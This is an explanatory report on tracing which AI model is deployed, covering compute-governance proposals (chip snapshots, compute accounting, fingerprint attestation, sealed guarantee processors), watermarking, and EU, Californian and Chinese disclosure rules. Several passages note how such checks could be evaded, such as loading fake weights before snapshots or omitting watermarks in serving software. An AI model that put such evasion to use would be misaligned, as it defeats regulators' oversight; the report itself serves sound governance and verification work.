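An attestation from one server doesn't show what the host's other servers are doing. Someone would have to know how many AI chips the host has and account for the work of all of them to rule out a cheaper model running on an undisclosed server. Governments face a larger version of this problem when they want to know whether a company or a rival country is secretly training a dangerous model. Researchers in compute governance propose to solve it by tracking AI chips and recording what their owners do with them.

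Computing power attracts regulators partly because it is physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a file of weights without leaving a trace, but training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a few companies dominate both making these chips and renting out their computing power. A government can therefore find the chips, count them and deny someone access to them.

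However, a count of chips reveals little about the models. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for crime requires the same hardware as training one for social benefit, and that at most the code and data differ. The clinic's host could likewise run the October release or a cheaper substitute on the same processors. Several groups have therefore proposed also recording what the chips do.

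### What a cloud provider already knows

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do under rules against money laundering. A provider would protect models from theft, confirm the identities of its largest customers, record their use of computing power, check some of their claims and cut off those who break the rules.

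Providers already collect much of this information to bill customers and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use non-confidential data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one for many users, and to estimate how many calculations the job took. The provider would usually keep the detailed records itself, and regulators could demand them after an incident or with a warrant.

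These records are weak evidence of a model's identity. A provider can't check a job's code or data, or block one particular model, without looking at the customer's files. If the clinic's vendor had rented its servers from a cloud company, that company could confirm that the vendor's account was using four GPUs on the morning of 3 November, but not which weights were on them. That would still help the inspector, because the date and the customer's name would come from a company with less to lose in the dispute.

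Records of computing use are no longer independent when an AI developer owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a developer can't avoid them by using its own computers, but the developer would then be keeping records on itself. Developers could also split a job among several providers, so the proposal includes standard reports that regulators can combine.

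The United States had started to build part of this system. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Ansari lists the order as revoked. He also points out that customers are harder to identify when they run models than when they train them. Training is usually a long job for one large company, whereas a model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other software.

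### Chips that keep evidence of training

Shavit's design would produce a record of lineage. It relies on a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, and on occasional visits by inspectors:

1. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It saves a hash of the copy on the chip or sends it to a trusted server.
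2. The owner keeps a "training transcript" containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to supply a transcript that would have produced those weights. The inspectors test whether it is genuine, using methods meant to keep the owner's data and weights secret.
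5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

The snapshots have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one.

Shavit describes the transcripts as provenance for the logged weights. They would be much stronger evidence than the training-data list in a C2PA manifest. A vendor that trained on pictures from hospital websites but declared a licensed collection would have to explain how the licensed pictures could have produced the weights on its chips.

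Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden training run of about 10^25 calculations. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in use will have logged at least one within 30 days. The chance of missing the run is then:

```
chance that a random chip holds evidence
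    = (314 / 100,000) x 0.95  =  0.298%

chance that n inspections all miss it
    = (1 - 0.00298)^n
```

A 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating chip would require about 771 inspections over the year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. A run 13 times as large would take 60 inspections, while one the size of GPT-3's training, which is small by current standards, would take about 24,300. Shavit also estimated that watching for runs of 10^25 calculations across ten million faster chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

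The clinic's vendor would probably not appear in these records, because Shavit excludes small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of large models. The records might show how the open model's developer produced weights A, but not how the vendor turned them into B. Shavit suggests that the firmware could log the weights of models in use in a similar way, which would make the records more relevant to investigating the wrong dose.

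Shavit calls the design high-level and lists problems that researchers would have to solve. The firmware needs to find the weights in memory, and there is no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original, and the result might not match exactly because of small differences between chips.

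### Accounting for all the computing power

Even accurate logs don't show what an owner did on chips that nobody inspected. To address this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that owners of large computing clusters confidentially declare what they own and how they use it. A government body or a third party would then check that the declared models and outputs were produced as described and follow the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

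They describe six fairly independent ways to do this, which they call layers. One uses security features inside AI chips. Another uses devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a third combines sensors, such as power meters, with reruns of some of the declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence gathering. A complete version of any one layer could in principle be sufficient on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others.

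The sensor layer depends on what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If power readings suggest that a data centre was busy all month, its declared jobs should add up to roughly a month's work, and any large difference needs an explanation. This could expose a host that shows inspectors one server running its declared jobs and runs something else on the rest.

Checking with sensors would work for a national AI programme but probably not for the clinic's host. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and expect small deployments to fall within the sensors' margin of error. Chip features and network devices might work better, because they could show exactly what code and data the chips handle.

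One of Baker and colleagues' sample rules closely matches the inspector's problem. If a country promises others remote access to a particular model, the others need to confirm that the answers come from that model. For this kind of claim, they outline certificates backed by hardware that runs only approved system software and can sign messages.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until much more research is done, although Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified. Some of the necessary hardware is already in limited use. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used protected processors to run confidential safety tests.

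### A registry of models and a ledger of what chips load

Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assume that states won't let rivals see their models. They propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Equipment at the operator's site would produce cryptographic commitments, short values that work like hashes, for the operator's data, code and weights. The operator would later send the data, code and weights themselves to the neutral centre, whose computers would check that they matched the commitments, test them against the rules and release only the result. One version of the scheme gets the commitments from existing protected processors, and the other from new devices in the network of the operator's data centre.

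An appendix to their report has three ideas that are more directly about which model is running:

- **A model registry** would hold a fingerprint of each model, along with its creator, its test results and the computing power used to train it, including the training of any earlier models that went into it.
- **A fingerprint attestation** would show that a particular chip has a particular model in its memory.
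- **A tenancy ledger** would be a list, kept by the chip, of the fingerprint of every model it has loaded and when.

The ledger is almost exactly what the inspector needs for 3 November. With the registry, she might also be able to use the fingerprint to find the model's safety tests. But if the fingerprint were an ordinary hash, the clinic's compressed copy would need its own entry, which a registry limited to famous base models wouldn't have.

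Simple fingerprint attestation would use the chip's signed reports. Harack and colleagues also suggest a version that would still work if someone had stolen the chip's signing key. A checker would give the chip a calculation that it could finish in about 50 milliseconds only if the whole model was already in memory. Loading a different model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running a substitute would answer too late. Testing all the declared chips at once would also stop one machine running the declared model from answering for the others. Designing a suitable calculation is still an open problem.

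They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within about five years of serious effort. They think new network devices might take only months to develop and install, whereas new features in AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware.

### A second processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most extensive records. Its design, commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" that can monitor all data going in and out. If anyone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys.

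The guarantee processor would sign receipts describing which data the chip processed and how. Each receipt would build on earlier ones, so a checker could in principle trace a model back to the random weights it started from. The receipts could include hashes of the training data. Once the model was in use, further receipts could show that it had passed a required test or that certain safeguards were on. To protect secrets, a group of devices could combine their receipts into one statement, for example that training stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact amount.

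If every step in the assistant's history had run on such hardware, the inspector could follow signed receipts from A to B to C without relying on the vendor's account. If even one step had run on an ordinary GPU, there would be a gap in the receipts.

The same processor could enforce rules. It might block a training run above some size, require a licence from a regulator, or stop the chip from working until its owner installed an update. Petrie and colleagues say they have only sketched these mechanisms roughly and aren't sure all of them are practical. They also note that the hardware can't determine why someone is using a model. A search for flaws in a hospital's software looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

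| Proposal | Who holds the record | Who checks it | Evidence about the model | Stage when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | The cloud provider | The provider, and regulators on request | Whether a large job is training or use, and its size | Providers already collect much of the data |
| Shavit | The chip's owner, with hashes on the chip or a trusted server | Inspectors | The data and settings behind the logged weights | High-level design |
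| Baker and colleagues | The owner of the computing cluster | A government body or third party | Whether declared models and outputs came about as described | Staff-based methods nearly ready, most technical ones not |
| Harack and colleagues | The operator, and possibly a registry | Other states, through a neutral data centre | The model's fingerprint and when a chip loaded it | Partly existing hardware, with the identity ideas in outline |
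| Petrie and colleagues | The sealed devices | Anyone who receives the signed receipts | Training data, computing power and safeguards | Rough sketches |

### Chip location and the Chip Security Act

Lawmakers have made more progress on the simpler question of where the chips are. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply shows that the chip can't be far away. Petrie and colleagues expect this to identify the country but usually nothing more precise. The chip also needs a secure way to prove its identity, or a different chip could reply in its place.

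The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes three possible methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026, the Act was one of three chip security bills that the Senate might include in its annual defence bill.

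The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Foster also said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions, so his account is the only evidence of the company's private view.

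None of the three methods would identify which model a chip is running. A chip that is legally in Virginia can run the October release in the morning and a substitute in the afternoon without moving. At best, the inspector could use a location check to confirm which country the host's servers are in, which might matter if the clinic's contract says where patients' data must stay.

### No direct link to the provenance standards yet

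A search found no compute-governance proposal that uses C2PA credentials, SLSA provenance or model signatures. The nearest work is in AI supply-chain security. Intel's Atlas framework already combines C2PA manifests with reports from protected processors, but it is designed to document a model's development for people who choose to use the framework, not to find hidden training.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) suggests that cloud companies could host its training platform with the backing of a government consumer protection agency. The platform issues signed bills of materials, so the clinic's inspector would have a lineage record from someone other than the vendor. However, developers would have to accept a rigid training process, and the platform cannot detect models they train elsewhere.

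The records also wouldn't match automatically. Each of Shavit's chips hashes the piece of the weights in its own memory, possibly halfway through training, while an OpenSSF signature covers hashes of finished files. An inspector with both records for the same model would see unrelated values.

### Independent evidence and its price

Supporters of these proposals want evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Heim and colleagues argue that governments currently rely on AI companies' own reports, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on independently confirming how developers trained a model, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. The clinic's case supports this argument because most of the records about the assistant come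 from its vendor.

A common objection is that too much computing happens outside any system of records. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Anyone who has copied a model's weights can also run it on consumer hardware. Ansari cites critics who argue that efficient open-weight models have made control through large data centres partly obsolete. Developers can also improve a model's performance after training, for instance by having it attempt a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, this might reduce the training needed for a capability from 10^26 calculations to 10^24.

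Supporters accept much of this. Petrie and colleagues expect to govern only the most compute-intensive models, and Baker and colleagues think the aim should be to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread. These are reasonable grounds for monitoring frontier models, but that would do little for the clinic, because its compressed assistant might need only a few chips.

Determined states are another difficulty. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use and found that 15 had some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that attestation able to withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research.

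The need for secrecy also limits what anyone will agree to record. Companies want to protect their weights and methods, and Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to accept only very coarse checks on where their chips are. The neutral data centre is meant to get around this, but rival states would have to trust it with some of their most valuable secrets.

The records could also help a government spy on or control its citizens. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule, or leaving out enforcement altogether. In their view, devices that only verify claims would give states no new power of coercion. This seems too optimistic, because a government that can demand receipts for everything a data centre does has considerable power over the people who use it. Shavit rules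 out monitoring personal computers on ethical grounds, even though this leaves small models uncovered.

Ansari points out that privacy is a bigger problem for models in use than for training, because monitoring individual requests exposes what people ask. At the clinic, it would expose patients' questions about their medicines. A tenancy ledger would be much less intrusive because it would list only models and times. But it is among the least developed of these ideas, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could secure it without relying on the chip's own key.

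## What do laws require to be recorded, and who may see it?

The EU, California and China already require companies to keep or publish some records about their AI, although a ledger of every model a chip has loaded is still only an idea. None of the rules described below requires a hash of a deployed model's weights. Most require records that identify a company or a product, so what the inspector can learn about the model depends on where the clinic is and which authority she works for.

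### Europe's duty to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that software can detect that the content is artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), older systems had until 2 December, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

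The mark doesn't have to identify a model. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. Signatories must record in signed metadata whether AI generated or altered a file. The code recommends that they also record the time and the names of the system and its provider, but this is voluntary. Including the identifier and version of the underlying model is optional, and the code doesn't recommend it. The clinic's vendor could therefore follow the code without naming LeafletDraw or the model behind it.

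The inspector would usually learn which company signed the file. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) points out that it is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. A C2PA signature comes with the signer's certificate. But under the code, signatories should keep "business-sensitive information" out of the optional details, and a vendor might decide that this includes the name of its model supplier.

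The code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for most media files. For ordinary text, such as a chat answer, it requires only a watermark, on the assumption that such text can't hold metadata. (C2PA tries to get around this with invisible characters.) Very short text is exempt. The code mentions 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, as the length above which a watermark is necessary, and many answers about a dose are shorter than that.

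The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission's final guidance also excludes source code, translations and machine-to-machine outputs from the marking duty. So if an AI agent cancelled a prescription by sending a command to another program, the command would probably not need a mark.

The code's rules on detection would help the inspector more. Signatories must provide a free way to check for their marks, with unlimited use for regulators. She could download a signed result, which would contain a hash of the file she checked and be useful evidence later. If a company that built its own detector closes down without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. IPTC notes that by 2 February 2027 signatories must also adopt a common way to find the right detector. The inspector then shouldn't have to try every company's tool.

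Joining the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but marking content is mandatory. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek weren't on the list and would have to show by other means that they comply with Article 50.

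### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic announced a text watermark in August 2026 to comply with the AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a language model often has several almost equally good choices for the next word and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Someone with the key can later check whether a passage matches the choices the key would have produced. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

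By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that supported the watermark. It also covers text that customers get from Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services.

This could give the inspector evidence that the vendor doesn't control. Suppose the vendor had secretly built the assistant on Claude and told the clinic it used another company's model. The manifest would show whatever model name the vendor entered, but the answers might still contain Claude's watermark. The inspector couldn't tell from the watermark which Claude model wrote them. Anthropic says a watermark shows only that Claude was likely involved, and that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

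The watermark is also weakest in the part of the answer that matters most. Where only one word or number is right, the key cannot influence the choice without risking an error, so a dose would provide almost no evidence of the watermark. That evidence would have to come from the surrounding sentences, and a short answer might not have enough of them. For six older models, changing the settings that control randomness can also make the watermark unreliable.

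Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to read the Content Credentials on files made with Claude. The watermark detector is open only to selected businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, so the inspector could apply for access but a patient couldn't. The code permits this restriction because watermark detection is less reliable for ordinary text and could mislead the public.

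The clinic's real assistant runs on an open-weight model, which makes watermarking harder to enforce. The serving software adds the watermark as it generates the text, so whoever controls that software can leave the watermark out. If the marking duty covered the assistant, the vendor would break the law by leaving it out, but the base model's developer couldn't easily prevent that.

### Documents about the model itself

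Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation. The European Commission's AI Office and national AI authorities can ask to see it. Companies that build products on the model get a separate set of information.

The law firm Taylor Wessing lists some of the details that must be recorded, including the model's release date, architecture and number of parameters. These details describe a model much better than the mark on a picture does, but they don't identify its exact weights. A four-bit quantized copy has the same architecture and number of parameters as the original, and a later update might too.

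The European Commission can demand these documents, and *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine model developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. A health inspector probably has no such power and would need help from an authority that does.

Even the AI Office might find little about the clinic's assistant. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, so the base model may have no official file. The vendor may not have to write one either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning on medical conversations would take far less. Weights A, B and C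 in the earlier diagram of the assistant's lineage might therefore all lack the documentation that Article 53 describes.

### A public database that has to wait

The AI Act also provides for a public EU database of high-risk AI systems. Providers must register their name, the system's trade name and purpose, and any other reference needed to identify and trace the system. The required information doesn't include the base model or a hash of its weights. Systems for policing, migration and border control go in a section that the public can't see.

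The EU has postponed the rules for these systems through its Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the original rules would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

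The database is mainly for the stand-alone group. If the medicine assistant legally counted as a medical device, it would probably belong to the other group, and the inspector might not find it there even after 2028.

### California's required name and version

California requires more than the EU does. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) required a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. A 2025 law, AB 853, delayed the start to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed two further changes, SB 1000 and AB 2713.

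SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, took effect immediately. The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, which would have excluded the clinic's vendor. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the vendor is now covered if the public in California can use LeafletDraw. Where technically feasible, its hidden disclosure must contain:

- the provider's name
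- the name and "version information" of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

C2PA's AI disclosure assertion, by contrast, makes the model's name optional. California requires the name of a *system*, but its definition of a generative AI system doesn't separate the model from the product around it. "LeafletDraw, version 2.1" would probably be enough, and C2PA's softwareAgent field already holds that. The vendor could therefore comply with California law without naming the model in the credential.

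It's less clear what would happen if the vendor changed the weights on 2 November and kept calling the product version 2.1. A prosecutor could argue that the version information was then wrong. The vendor could answer that the law doesn't define a version, and that the product's other software hadn't changed. The vendor may also put the information on a permanent linked web page, so an inspector would want to save a copy in case the page changed.

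The law's main addition to the technical standards is a penalty. C2PA's checks can't detect a false name that the vendor has properly signed, but using one would probably violate California law. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, the vendor would owe $150,000 after 30 days. That could hurt a small vendor but would matter little to a large AI developer.

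SB 1000 sets a much higher penalty, $50,000 per violation, for falsely describing a system as assistive technology for people with disabilities. The Act won't apply to such systems until 2029, and lawmakers evidently thought companies might lie to get the exemption. They didn't set a similar penalty for lying about which system made a picture.

The disclosure rule doesn't cover text, so none of this applies to the wrong dose. Even for pictures, a developer who licenses its system to others doesn't have to monitor them. If the developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee that gets a warning has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If it doesn't, the developer must report the licensee to the state's Attorney General. The original Act required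 developers to revoke the licence.

From January 2027, sites that offer model weights for download must not knowingly provide a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This rule will be awkward to apply to weights because the software around an image model usually writes the metadata. A site may therefore lack some of the information it needs to judge whether the finished system will comply.

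### What the platforms must keep

AB 2713 revises the duties of platforms with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must look for provenance data and show users the name of the AI system that made or substantially altered a file. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), also forbids platforms to "knowingly strip" digital signatures or provenance data about the system where keeping them is technically feasible. The penalty is again $5,000 per violation per day.

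That would be a big change from October 2025, when all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed a video's credential. A patient looking at the syringe picture on Facebook could learn that LeafletDraw made it, and the inspector might not need the original file. A platform could still claim that its resizing software dropped the data by accident, but that excuse would be weaker after the first complaint.

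The duty applies only to data that follows a widely adopted specification from "an established standards-setting body". The law doesn't name C2PA. C2PA's specification probably qualifies, but a platform that didn't want to comply might point out that C2PA is an industry coalition and that ISO hasn't finished its version of the specification.

In California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Bontcheva and two other experts who led work on the EU code describe the two sets of rules as aligned. The rules do align on hidden marks and free detection tools, but they differ on identifying the system that made a file. California requires the system's name and version, while the EU code encourages only the name.

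### China's filing numbers

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required visible labels on many kinds of AI content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label states that the content is synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. It needn't name the model. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider may agree, but must keep records of this for at least six months. The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, and leave the penalties to other laws.

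A separate rule is closer to what the inspector wants. Companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, after a security assessment. In April 2024, the regulator announced that applications using a filed service should display the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Regulators publish lists of the filings, so a patient could look up the number without technical skill.

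This is probably the most useful of the public rules discussed here for an overseer, because it applies to the deployed product rather than to each file the product generates. It also covers chat assistants. But a filing number, like a product name, isn't tied to one set of weights, so the inspector would still need the host's records or an attestation to check which weights are in use.

| Rule | What the record must identify | Who can read it | Penalty |
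|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Only that the content is artificial | The public, with text watermark detection sometimes limited to experts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU model documentation | The developer and the model, but not exact weights | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU high-risk database, after the postponement | The provider and the product | Mostly the public | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
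| California hidden disclosure | The provider, and the product's name and version | The public, through a free tool | $5,000 per violation per day |
| California platform duties, from 2027 | The product's name | The platform's users | $5,000 per violation per day |
| China's hidden labels | The provider | Platforms, and anyone who can read the metadata | Set by other laws |
| China's filing display | The model's name and filing number | The public | Set by other laws |

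### Records that expose people

More detailed records would help the inspector, but they could also identify people who have done nothing wrong. California's hidden disclosure contains a unique identifier and the time a file was made, neither of which names the user. But if the provider's records connect that identifier to an account, anyone who obtains those records can find out who made the picture. That might matter a great deal to a nurse who made an anonymous poster about unsafe staffing.

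SB 1000 gives personal information some protection. The free checking tool can't display it unless the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it. Before agreeing, they must be told that the information will become part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" and that nobody can retract it from copies already circulating. The law also limits what providers may collect from people who use the tool.

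WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, asked for stronger privacy protection in its comments on the second draft of the EU code. It proposed that provenance records contain personal data only where this is strictly necessary or the user has chosen it, and that signatories be able to delete personal information when the person asks or when the record doesn't need it. The proposal would not let signatories delete other provenance data.

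This distinction is sensible because the nurse has a privacy interest in her name and a patient has one in his diagnosis, but the vendor has no comparable privacy interest in the name of its model. A rule that protected all provenance data equally would let companies cite their customers' privacy to justify hiding their own choices.

The final code keeps privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them, and they should preferably be stored separately from the AI label. However, its rule on preserving existing metadata has no explicit exception for personal information, although EU data protection law still applies.

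Redaction, the removal of selected details from a record, suits this distinction well if the record must show that something was removed. C2PA already requires a signer to declare a redaction, so the inspector would know that someone had removed an assertion and could ask why. Redaction doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, so it's safer to leave the nurse's name out from the start.

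Cryptographers have also designed signatures that reveal less about the signer. With a group signature, any member of a group can sign, and a checker learns only that one of them did. In some versions, a designated authority can later identify the signer. A hospital could use this to show that a staff member had approved the leaflet without publishing their name. If the leaflet caused harm, a court could order the hospital to name the person.

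Group signatures would be a poor choice for the vendor's own signature, which is mainly useful for identifying the company responsible. If 200 software companies shared one group, a patient would learn only that one of them had made the faulty picture. This kind of privacy is better suited to individuals than to companies.

The EU code lets companies keep logs of AI outputs to help with detection, but doesn't require it. Users must have control over what the company records and for how long, and the company must delete logged outputs as soon as they have served their purpose. The code also states that it creates no general duty to retain prompts. These rules protect patients' privacy but may leave the inspector without a record of the wrong answer. Signed copies that patients save themselves, like WhatsApp's, seem a better remedy than making the host store everyone's conversations.

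### Trade secrets and records for regulators

Companies may also object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. The strength of this objection depends on what the record contains. Training data, training methods and architecture can be valuable to a competitor, but the name of a base model is usually much less valuable. Cursor, for instance, eventually published an account of how it had built Composer 2 from Kimi. A hash of the weights reveals even less. A public history of hashes would show customers when a model had changed, which some vendors may dislike but the clinic needs to know.

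The usual approach is to show sensitive details only to regulators. The AI Act does this with model documentation, which authorities must keep confidential. An inspector could then examine a vendor's medical dataset without the vendor's competitors seeing it. This also avoids publishing details that would help someone attack the system.

Regulators have to know what to ask for, though, and have enough staff to read the answers. Outsiders, not regulators, found the fault in Nikon's camera and the link between Composer 2 and Kimi. Both might have gone undetected for much longer if regulators alone had been able to examine these products.

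A vendor could reasonably publish the product's name, the base model's name, the version and a hash of the current weights, and give the training data and full lineage to the authorities in confidence. It could also publish a hash of the confidential file. The public couldn't read the file, but an inspector who received a file after a complaint could use the hash to check whether it was the same one.
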